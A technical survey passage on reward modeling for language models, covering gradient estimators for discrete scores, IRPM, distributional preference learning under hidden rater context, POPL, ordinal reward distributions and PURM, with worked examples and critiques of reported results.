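The pathwise gradient does not work for discrete scores. Suppose the score is 8 with probability θ and 7 otherwise. The average of any function f is $(1-\theta)f(7)+\theta f(8)$, and its derivative in θ is $f(8)-f(7)$. A pathwise estimate uses only the derivatives f′(7) and f′(8). A smooth function can be flat at both points and still rise between them, so no weighting of the two derivatives equals $f(8)-f(7)$ for every f. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves this for the common discrete distributions.

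He and Wu also describe approximations. The Gumbel–Softmax method replaces the discrete draw with a continuous blend, and a temperature setting controls how close the blend is to a real draw. Lower temperatures reduce the bias but can increase the variance. Straight-through estimators keep the discrete draw but use a substitute derivative in the backward pass. He and Wu's own method chooses weights that are exact when f is a polynomial up to a chosen degree. For other smooth functions, the bias depends on how far they depart from such a polynomial.

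These approximations are unnecessary when the reward can take only a fixed list of values. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one version of their model to assign a probability to each score on such a list, and they compute the choice probability by summing over all pairs of scores. A scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 terms, which a computer can sum almost instantly.

The score-function gradient can be used for critiques because, as Parmas and colleagues note, it requires only a reward for each sample and the gradient of the sample's log-probability. A language model provides that log-probability by summing the log-probabilities of the sample's tokens. The exact sum cannot be computed because there are far too many possible critiques. A continuous blend is not practical either, since each word depends on the words before it and the model cannot continue normally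 from a mixture of words.

### IRPM

*IRPM* (Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling; Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model in this way. The model scores one response at a time, but its training data consist only of comparisons, so nobody has to label responses with scores.

For each comparison, the model writes G critiques with scores $u_1,\dots,u_G$ for the chosen response and G more with scores $v_1,\dots,v_G$ for the rejected one. Comparing every score in one group with every score in the other gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the Bradley–Terry probability:

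$$\hat p = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^G\sum_{j=1}^G \sigma(u_i - v_j).$$

With G = 4, eight written judgments yield 16 comparisons. The double sum splits into one reward per judgment (a "rollout" in reinforcement learning). The reward for a judgment of the chosen response is the average of $\sigma(u_i-v_j)$ over the rejected group, so it increases with the judgment's score. For a judgment of the rejected response, the reward decreases as the score increases.

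Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then updates the model. In each group of four, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the whole judgment, including the critique. This is the score-function gradient with the group average as its baseline, plus limits on how much one update can change the model.

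The reward here is $\hat p$ rather than its logarithm, which avoids the bias from the previous section because $\hat p$ equals p on average for any G. But the method no longer maximizes the likelihood of the comparisons, because its gradient lacks the factor 1/p, which gives extra weight to pairs the model gets badly wrong.

When Song and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with this soft version of the reward, the scores within a group spread further apart until training collapsed. They blame the reward, which keeps growing with the score gap even after the order is right, and GRPO's normalization, which amplifies the differences between rewards. Arithmetic supports the second explanation, since rewards of 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996 have the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the gradient shrinks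 once a pair is clearly in the right order, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales it back up to full size.

The version that worked best, IRPM-Mean, replaces the soft reward with a pass or fail. A judgment of the chosen response earns +1 if its score exceeds the rejected group's mean by more than a margin δ, and −1 otherwise. A judgment of the rejected response has to fall below the chosen group's mean by the same margin. Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7.5, 7 and 5, the rejected response gets 6.5, 6, 5 and 4.5, and δ is zero. The rejected group's mean is 5.5, and the chosen group's judgments earn:

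| Score | Soft reward | Advantage | Pass-or-fail reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 | +1 | 0.58 |
| 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.59 | +1 | 0.58 |
| 7.0 | 0.79 | 0.26 | +1 | 0.58 |
| 5.0 | 0.39 | −1.70 | −1 | −1.73 |

The soft reward is higher for the 8 than for the 7, so it keeps pushing scores up, while the pass-or-fail rule gives both the same reward. With that rule, all four scores of the rejected response get +1 because they are below the chosen group's mean of 6.9. Their advantages are therefore zero, and that group causes no update.

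Song and colleagues tried three further rules. The first uses the median instead of the mean and did about as well. The second rewards each judgment by the share of opposing scores it beats, which was stable but noisier. The third requires a score to clear a confidence bound on the other group's mean. It rarely gave a positive reward, so the model had less to learn from. Models trained with each of the three rules still outperformed the untrained model.

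The training data were about 21,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset in which raters also record how strong their preference is. Song and colleagues dropped the weak preferences and set δ to 0 for "better" and 1 for "much better". They then compared several reward models with the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone and the same data, by their average accuracy on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

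| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, single score | 71.6% |
| Untrained model, prompted to judge | 72.9% |
| IRPM-Mean | 77.1% |
| Generative model that compares two responses directly | 77.7% |

IRPM-Mean beat the Bradley–Terry model by 5.5 points, but even before training, it was 1.3 points ahead of the Bradley–Terry model. Part of the advantage therefore comes from letting a capable model reason before it scores, and about 4 points come from training. In a smaller test with an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the critique lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 71.6%.

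The same 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.6% accuracy with G = 2 samples, 74.0% with G = 4 and 73.7% with G = 8. Sampling temperature controls how much the judgments vary, and accuracy was again highest at the middle setting, with 72.1% at 0.3, 74.0% at 1.0 and 73.1% at 1.5. If the judgments hardly vary, all members of a group earn nearly the same reward and the group contains little information, but too much variation makes the comparisons noisy.

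Sampling also helps after training. Averaging eight scores per response raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%. Some of this gain comes from breaking ties, which are common because the model often gives both responses the same score. Ties fell from about 7.5% of pairs to 0.4%, weighted the same way as the accuracy figures. Because a tie counts as half a correct answer, breaking ties can add at most about 3.6 points, so averaging must also have corrected some wrong orderings. Song and colleagues only average out the spread of the scores. They do not test whether it is wider for responses on which raters disagree, and the two reward rules that performed best also produced the smallest spread.

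Using IRPM as the training signal raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 47.9% to 54.0%, and to 56.6% when the reward was an average of four scores. Judging responses one at a time also saves computation. For eight responses to a prompt, IRPM needs eight judgments, while RRM, which compares responses in pairs, used 32. Training the IRPM reward model and then a policy took 129 hours in total. The same two stages took 168 hours with RM-R1, another pairwise model, and 59 hours with a plain Bradley–Terry model, which writes no text.

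## Reward distributions that capture disagreement among raters

IRPM's scores vary because the model writes a new critique each time, and its training does not tie that variation to the raters. In distributional preference learning (DPL), by contrast, Siththaranjan and colleagues define a response's reward distribution as the range of values the response has for different people, or for one person under different circumstances.

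### Hidden context

Raters' choices depend on things that a reward model never receives as input, such as who the rater is, which instructions the rater followed, or whether the rater was paying attention. Siththaranjan and colleagues call all of this hidden context. They write the utility of an option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. If raters pick the option with the higher utility and flip a coin when two are equal, the share who pick a over b is

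$$p(a,b) = P_z\bigl(u(a,z) > u(b,z)\bigr) + \tfrac12\,P_z\bigl(u(a,z) = u(b,z)\bigr).$$

Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, or leave it out. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while 20% need it and gain 10. Mentioning it has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. But 80% of the votes go against mentioning it, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward for mentioning it minus the reward for leaving it out is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Reinforcement learning would then train the chatbot not to mention the grant.

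### Preference learning as a voting rule

With more than two options, the outcome is not a simple majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters place it above the others. For n options,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac1n \sum_b p(a,b), \qquad p(a,a) = \tfrac12 .$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, with all pairs compared equally often, and a model that can give any option any reward. The proof starts from the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss, which for each pair is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, the slopes for all pairs that include a must add up to zero:

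$$\sum_{b\ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b\ne a} p(a,b).$$

An option with a higher reward has a larger sum on the left, so it must also have a larger sum on the right, which is the Borda count up to constants. A small penalty on the size of the rewards does not change the order.

The paper gives an example with three options in which the result is surprising. The 60% of raters who love A all value B at 3, and the 10% who dislike B are among those who get nothing from A. The last column gives the rewards that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, with C set to zero:

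| Option | Utility | Expected utility | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Response A has the highest expected utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the other two, B and C. The reward model still ranks B first, because 90% of raters prefer B to C. If no comparisons had included C, A would have ranked first. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

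The Borda count gives little weight to strong feelings because it is equivalent to averaging, over raters, the option's percentile in each rater's own ranking. A gain of 10 counts no more than a gain of 0.1 if both move the option up by one place. This hurts the students who need the grant. In other cases it may be desirable, since a small group with extreme preferences can dominate a rule that weighs intensity.

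The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who love A claimed to like C better than B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and A would win. Other voting rules can use the same data, such as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by majority and puts A first here. A developer could apply it by training a model to predict p(a, b) for every pair and computing the winner from those predictions.

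No rule can recover expected utility from comparisons in every case. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. B could be worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1, or it could be worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Raters would split 50–50 between A and B in both cases. If raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by expected utility. The advice about the Pell Grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

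### Two models and a measure of explained variance

DPL replaces the single reward with a distribution over rewards. The mean-and-variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response and uses the Thurstone formula as its likelihood. The categorical model outputs a probability for each of n evenly spaced scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$. If a rater prefers a to b, its loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\log \sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n P(u_i\mid a)\,P(u_j\mid b)\;t_{ij}, \qquad t_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & u_i > u_j\\ \tfrac12 & u_i = u_j\\ 0 & u_i < u_j.\end{cases}$$

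Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten scores between 0 and 1 in their categorical model. To stabilize training, they added a bonus with a weight of 0.1 for distributions with high entropy. The bonus rewards spread whether or not raters disagree, so the model's spread does not measure disagreement alone.

To measure how much hidden context a whole dataset contains, they borrow the coefficient of determination from regression:

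$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[\mu(a)] + \mathbb E_a[s^2(a)]}.$$

If the mean rewards have a variance of 9 across responses and the reward distributions for individual responses have an average variance of 1, then $r^2$ is 0.9. A low $r^2$ suggests that much of what determines people's choices is missing from the model's input.

The first experiment used artificial data in which each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Every rater valued options below 0.8 at a. For options from 0.8 upwards, half the raters assigned a value of 2a and the other half assigned zero. The expected utility of every option is therefore a, so the best option is 1. However, its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as that of option 0.45, because half the raters rank it at the bottom. The ordinary model's rewards followed the Borda count closely and dropped sharply at 0.8. The DPL models gave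 high variances above 0.8, where the raters disagreed.

### Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset

For language models, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. Raters chose the more helpful response in one part of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other. Combining the two parts hides which question the rater was answering.

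At first this did not work, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behavior, so a model could recognize them and apply the right standard. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. Because the researchers created the conflict deliberately, the experiment leaves open how much hidden context DPL would find in data that raters produced on their own.

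Both reward models were fine-tuned from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both models, the lower $r^2$ on the combined data reflects the conflict between the two sets of labels, but the level of $r^2$ also depends on the type of model. A developer with one dataset and an $r^2$ of 0.53 could not tell from that number alone whether the raters had followed different standards.

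The second test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In each pair, one response complied and the other was safe. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the harmful response, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons:

| Model | Training labels | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
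|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by 0.01 quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 0.01 quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

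The 0.01 quantile is the value that the reward exceeds with 99% probability. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is μ − 2.33s. Suppose a harmful response has a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The harmful response has the higher mean, but its 0.01 quantile is −1.79, lower than the refusal's −0.43.

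All of the improvement comes from this cautious scoring. Both DPL models preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary model did when they were scored by their means. Using the quantile reduced the categorical model's failures to 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model, but helpfulness accuracy dropped two points.

Optimizing a lower quantile works here because the objection to a harmful response ought to prevail. It would not help the students in the paper's opening example, where mentioning the Pell Grant has a utility of −1 for most users and +10 for the rest, and leaving it out scores 0. The 0.01 quantile for mentioning the grant is −1, so a policy that optimizes that quantile would leave it out, just as the ordinary policy does, even if the model had learned the distribution perfectly. A developer can use the variance to find disputes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues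 recommend that people look at such cases, but the variance does not show which side should prevail.

### What the learned variance means

The Thurstone likelihood stays the same when all means and standard deviations are scaled together, so a standard deviation of 2 cannot be interpreted on its own. Only ratios can be meaningful, such as one response having twice the spread of another. The measure $r^2$ is a ratio, so rescaling does not change it. However, comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a free constant for each prompt, and these constants affect $r^2$ by adding to the variance of the means across the dataset.

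Even the ratios require more data than most developers collect. For one prompt, n responses have n means and n standard deviations. The zero point and the scale are arbitrary, which leaves 2n − 2 quantities to learn from n(n − 1)/2 pairwise vote shares. Two responses give one share for two quantities, and three give three shares for four quantities, so a prompt needs at least four responses. Each share also requires votes from many raters. When a dataset has two responses and one label per prompt, the variances depend mostly on how the network generalizes from other prompts.

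Another problem is that both DPL models draw the two responses' rewards independently, even though the same rater judged both. Suppose that, for the necklace question, half the raters value the long, detailed answer at 10 and half at 0, while everyone values the short answer at 5. Suppose also that there is a second copy of the long answer with a spelling mistake that lowers its value by one point for every rater. Raters would split 50–50 between either long answer and the short one, but all of them would prefer the correct copy to the misspelled one.

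No Gaussian DPL model can fit these three results. The two even splits require all three means to be equal, whatever the variances, so the model also predicts an even split between the two copies. The categorical model can fit them, for instance by always scoring the correct copy 0.6 and the misspelled one 0.4, and scoring the short answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. But this solution assigns all the disagreement to the short answer, about which everyone agreed, and none to the long ones.

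The data cannot correct this mistake. A rater who values the long answer at 10 and the short one at 5 makes the same choices as a rater who values them at 5 and 0. Comparisons show how each rater orders the responses, but the spread of one response's rewards across raters also depends on each rater's zero point, which is unknown. This is a serious problem for cautious scoring, which penalizes whichever response is assigned the variance.

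When raters have to pick a winner, raters who are nearly indifferent look the same in the data as raters who disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when preference data can separate persistent differences between raters from indifference hidden by the forced choice. To help distinguish the two, researchers could show raters the same pair twice to check whether their choices are stable, and offer "about the same" as an answer so that indifferent raters can say so.

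Graded answers can also fix the scale. Zhang and colleagues train a mean-and-variance model on the labels of all annotators, with a rule that maps each reward difference to a preference label. The model predicts a probability for each label, and training minimizes the KL divergence from the annotators' labels. If the rule counts any difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie and the two means are equal, the model predicts 38% ties when the difference has a standard deviation of 1, and 8% when the standard deviation is 5. Near-ties and splits now produce different losses, and multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten changes the loss. Fixing two points, as on a thermometer, also removes two free quantities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this by adding two anchors to the Gaussian reward model, and tests it on four datasets that have several annotations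 per comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state that DPL models only the uncertainty from hidden context, so its distributions need not narrow to a point even with infinite data. The variance therefore does not measure a lack of data. If the training data contain no Quechua, the network still outputs a standard deviation for a Quechua prompt, but nothing in the loss makes it large. One way to estimate both kinds of uncertainty is to train an ensemble of DPL models. The spread within each model's distribution would reflect disagreement among raters, and the differences between models would reflect a lack of data.

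### Keeping each group's preferences together

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that DPL discards what they call persistent annotator identity. For example, a robot might pass through two of three states. States A and B are each worth 1 to the first group of people and 0 to the second, and the values for C are reversed. DPL learns the same distribution for all three states, a half chance of 1 and a half chance of 0. It therefore can't distinguish a route through A and B, which gives everything to the first group, from a route through B and C, which gives each group the same.

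They accept that this loss does not matter when a language model produces a single response, because the risk of that response depends only on its own distribution. That is true once the distribution is known, but the necklace example shows that identity matters during learning, because the model cannot assign the disagreement to the right response without it.

Their alternative, Pareto optimal preference learning (POPL), keeps a population of complete reward functions. The hope is that every group of like-minded raters will find at least one that fits its preferences. A procedure called lexicase selection chooses which functions survive:

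1. Shuffle the comparisons into a random order.
2. Take the first comparison and discard all reward functions that rank the pair wrongly. If every function gets it wrong, keep them all.
3. Continue down the list until one function remains or the comparisons run out.
4. Copy the survivor into the next population, and repeat with a new shuffle until that population is full.
5. Add small random changes to the new population and start again.

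When two comparisons contradict each other, the one that comes first in the shuffle takes priority, so over many shuffles each side takes priority in some. An ordinary likelihood would instead combine the evidence into a compromise or the majority's view. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if raters make no errors, the policy that is best for each group is Pareto-optimal with respect to the comparisons, meaning it satisfies a combination of preferences that no other policy does. When raters do make errors, a careless label can come first in a shuffle just as easily as a minority's sincere preference, and the procedure preserves both.

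POPL found a suitable reward function for each of the two groups in the artificial data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. To choose among the candidates for a group, it needed a set of comparisons from that group 2% as large as the training set. Bayesian REX, which samples the last layer of a network, found a good function for only one group. This is expected of a posterior over a single shared reward, because more data make it concentrate on one function even when no single function is right.

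For the jailbreak test, POPL evolved a population of last layers for a trained Llama 2 reward model, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. With responses scored by the population's mean, POPL preferred the harmful response in 17.6% of pairs and had a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Scoring by the tenth percentile lowered these to 15.0% and 65.7%. The categorical DPL model's 13.4% is better by three pairs out of 187, too few to separate the methods. The difference is clearer with mean scoring, where POPL preferred the harmful response in 17.6% of pairs and categorical DPL in 32.1%.

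Bayesian REX scored the harmful response higher in 28.3% of pairs when it used the mean of its posterior and in 27.8% when it used the more cautious tenth percentile, which also lowered its helpfulness accuracy to 50.4%. Being cautious about the posterior therefore barely helped with conflict between raters.

### Distributions over quality scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds a categorical reward distribution from a language model's existing vocabulary. The prompt asks the model to rate a response from 1 to 9, and the method rescales the probabilities the model gives to the nine digits so that they add up to one. This requires no new head and only one pass through the network. The reward is the average of the distribution, $\sum_k k\,P(k)$.

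The ordinal model's training loss, $-\log P(S_{\text{chosen}} > S_{\text{rejected}})$, is the categorical DPL loss except that a tie counts as zero instead of one half. Suppose raters split evenly over a pair. In DPL, the model can give both responses a 5 with certainty, which predicts the split perfectly. In the ordinal model, that solution gives both outcomes a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite. The best solutions avoid ties. For example, the model can rate the first response 1 or 9 with equal probability and the second always 5, or the reverse. The loss therefore favors a distribution with two peaks even if every rater was indifferent.

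The paper presents reward distributions with several peaks as a way to capture disagreement among annotators. But its appendix defines disagreement narrowly, as annotators preferring the same response while rating the pair differently. For example, one annotator may call the two responses good and normal, while another calls them good and bad. This definition excludes the necklace raters, who prefer different responses. None of the experiments compares the learned distributions with the votes of several people.

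When raters agree, the loss pushes the scores towards the ends of the scale. Moving a small probability ε from score k to k + 1 for the chosen response raises the probability of the correct order by ε times the probability that the rejected response scores k. This change is never negative, so the chosen response drifts towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, even if both are good. To anchor the scale, the paper adds the quality labels bad (scores 1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) and good (7 to 9). GPT-4o supplied most of the labels, and the researchers corrected the mathematics and coding labels against known answers.

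Training at first counted only the block of score combinations that matched both labels. Moving probability to a higher score within this block does not improve the training objective, so responses of the same quality level end up with similar scores. The final method, region flooding tuning, extends the block to a triangle of combinations, which restores the incentive to separate the scores. Removing this extension lowered accuracy on one benchmark by 1.0 to 2.9 points.

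The models used Qwen2.5 backbones with 7 to 72 billion parameters and about 130,000 training examples. The most informative test replaced the ordinal loss with Bradley–Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter backbone, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four benchmarks. On role-playing dialogues, where human experts had assigned the quality labels, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mixed data achieved these average scores:

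| Method | Uses quality labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No | 66.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by quality difference | Yes | 67.9% |
| Ordinal model | No | 68.1% |
| Ordinal model with region flooding | Yes | 70.2% |

The paper also reports better calibration. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the calibration error was 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6% for the ordinal model and 5.2% with region flooding. The error was measured on the three quality levels, using reference labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. Region flooding trains on labels of this kind, so part of its advantage is expected. A low error means that the model's confidence in "good" or "bad" is about right, which is useful for setting a quality threshold but does not show that the spread of its predicted rewards matches the spread of human opinion.

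The accuracy results do not test the spread either, because they rely only on the average score. Using the most probable digit instead of the average lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced many ties. Much of the benefit of predicting nine probabilities therefore comes from a finer score. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for variance or entropy but leaves this to future work.

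A direct test requires several people's scores for the same response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares predicted reward distributions with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. Its measures include the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The baselines are a single point, one Gaussian for all responses, and the overall distribution of scores in the data. The last is an important control because a model could match human scores fairly well by learning how often raters use each number, without learning which responses divide them. The model's distributions had several peaks more often on examples where raters disagreed more strongly and were more polarized.

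## Adding a variance to the Bradley–Terry loss

In distributional preference learning, the response with the higher sampled reward always wins. Another approach keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but makes the two rewards inside it random. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* with a model called PURM. Its variance is meant to grow not only when raters contradict one another but also when a response is unlike the training data, so that it can be used to restrain a policy during reinforcement learning.

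### From two outputs to a loss

PURM's head outputs two numbers for each response, a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation. (Taking the exponential keeps the standard deviation positive.) The reward is Gaussian, and the probability that a rater picks A is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both rewards:

$$P(y_A\succ y_B\mid x)=\iint \sigma(r_A-r_B)\,\mathcal N(r_A;\mu_A,s_A^2)\,\mathcal N(r_B;\mu_B,s_B^2)\,dr_A\,dr_B .$$

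Sun and colleagues remove one of the integrals by substituting $z = r_A - r_B$ and $w = r_B$. The logistic function depends only on $z$, so the integral over $w$ involves only the two Gaussians and gives a Gaussian in $z$ with mean $m=\mu_A-\mu_B$ and variance $s^2=s_A^2+s_B^2$. This leaves the logistic-normal integral, which they estimate by sampling $z$. They train the network with pathwise gradients.

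A larger variance pulls the predicted probability towards one half, so maximum likelihood shrinks the variance when the rater picks the response with the higher mean and widens it when the rater picks the other. Sun and colleagues explain this by the curvature of the logistic function, which is concave above zero and convex below it. The paper's appendix swaps these two terms but reaches the right conclusion. The variance should therefore end up small where the model orders pairs correctly and large where it keeps getting them wrong.

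### Where the code takes the logarithm

The appendix also prints the code for the loss, and the code does something else. It draws 1,000 values of z for a pair, computes $-\log\sigma(z)$ for each and averages the results. The likelihood requires the opposite order: first average the 1,000 values of $\sigma(z)$, then take the logarithm. With the average outside the logarithm, the 1,000 draws give a very precise estimate of the one-sample loss, which pushes the variance down on every pair. For a pair with m = 1, the two losses are:

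| Loss | Rater picks | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the average (the equation) | A | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Logarithm of the average (the equation) | B | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| Average of the logarithms (the code) | A | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Average of the logarithms (the code) | B | 1.41 | 1.64 |

Under the equation, a wider distribution lowers the loss when the model was wrong, but under the printed code it never does. Correcting the code takes one line, but without that correction the explanation of how the variance emerges does not apply. Another part of the code passes lists under names it never defines, so the printed code is only a sketch, and the experiments may have used a different version.

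*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) documents a similar mistake. Its network predicts a robot's motion together with a variance, and the training loss is the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution. On average, this loss equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so reducing the variance always lowers it. In the released model, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error one step ahead. Training with the likelihood instead stopped the collapse, but the predicted standard deviation was then almost the same for every input. Correcting the order of operations in PURM may likewise be necessary but not sufficient.

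### Uncertainty as overlap

Sun and colleagues do not use the standard deviation itself as the measure of uncertainty. They argue that a spread matters only in relation to the distances between rewards. A standard deviation of 10 is harmless, for instance, if the nearest other rewards are 10,000 points away. They therefore measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

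$$\mathrm{BC}(A,B)=\int\!\sqrt{p_A(r)\,p_B(r)}\,dr=\sqrt{\frac{2s_As_B}{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{4(s_A^2+s_B^2)}\right).$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two reward densities. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. If A has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6, and B has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8, the first factor is 0.980, the second is 0.779, and the coefficient is 0.76. If the means were four points apart, the coefficient would be 0.02.

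The uncertainty u of a response is its average overlap with many other responses, including responses to other prompts. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives the mean minus a penalty, $\mu - \lambda u$.

Averaging over prompts creates a problem that the paper does not discuss. Comparisons determine each prompt's rewards only up to an added constant. Changing this constant does not affect the model's predictions, but it changes how much that prompt's rewards overlap with those of all other prompts.

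### Accuracy, flipped labels and unfamiliar domains

The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained on four public preference datasets. In a revised version of the paper from May 2025, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.2% for PURM, 82.9% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 84.8% for the mean of five Bradley–Terry models. The April version breaks the results down by domain. Its figures differ, but they rank the three methods in the same order on average:

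| Domain | Bradley–Terry | Ensemble of five | PURM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 48.8% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Safety | 75.3% | 78.5% | 76.8% |
| Reasoning | 93.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

The second output therefore does not reduce accuracy, and PURM, a single model, comes close to the accuracy of the five-model ensemble. But the paper gives no error bars, so we can't tell how much of a one- or two-point gap is due to chance.

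Adding a variance barely improved the predicted probabilities in the Chat Hard domain, which contains deliberately tricky pairs. All three models were right about half the time, so their predicted probabilities should have been near 50%. Always predicting 50% gives an average loss of 0.69. PURM's loss was 1.02, compared with 1.04 for the ordinary model, so it gave the wrong response a high probability on many of these pairs.

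Sun and colleagues then tested the overlap score directly. To simulate inconsistent raters, they reversed a fraction of the training labels. The average uncertainty on RewardBench rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preference.

A model could produce this expected pattern without learning anything about variance. If 10% of the labels are reversed on a pair where raters would otherwise be unanimous, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With 30% reversed it is 0.85, and with 50% it is zero. If every response had a fixed standard deviation of 0.5, the overlap between the two reward distributions would be 0.09, 0.70 and 1.00 at these three noise levels, and 0.09 again with 90% reversed. Noisier labels bring the means closer together, and this alone raises the overlap.

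For unfamiliar data, they used five datasets from other domains and compared the average overlap with the familiar chat data:

| Data | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Chat (familiar) | 0.031 |
| Mathematics, first dataset | 0.058 |
| Mathematics, second dataset | 0.050 |
| Legal questions | 0.058 |
| Chinese | 0.046 |
| Japanese | 0.065 |

The increases range from 48% to 110%, but again there could be a simpler explanation: the means may be closer together, which makes the distributions overlap more. A model that can't tell good legal answers from bad ones may give them all similar scores, and responses in a dataset on one narrow subject may have similar scores anyway. Repeating the test with the same standard deviation for every response would show whether the model's second output, the standard deviation, contributes anything.

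The low average overlap for chat data, 0.031, suggests that the variance may contribute little there. If the means are normally distributed and all responses have the same standard deviation, this overlap implies a standard deviation of about 2% of the spread of the means. A value this small is consistent with the printed loss having pushed the variance towards zero, but the correct likelihood could also produce it where the model orders pairs well.

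### Reinforcement learning with the overlap penalty

For the main experiment, Sun and colleagues split the preference data in half. They trained the reward models under test on one half, and used the other to train a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with PPO. From step 100 on, they reduced each response's reward by ten times the response's overlap with up to 10,000 earlier responses.

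In the April version, policies trained with the Bradley–Terry reward and with the multi-head method of Yan and colleagues both began to lose true quality at around step 1,500. The five-model ensemble and a model trained on augmented data lasted slightly longer, while PURM lasted until around step 3,000 and reached the highest peak. In the revised version, PURM peaked at step 960 with a win rate of 54.7%, and Bradley–Terry peaked at step 640 with 49.1%. PURM therefore lasted 1.5 times as long as Bradley–Terry, rather than the two to three times claimed in the April version.

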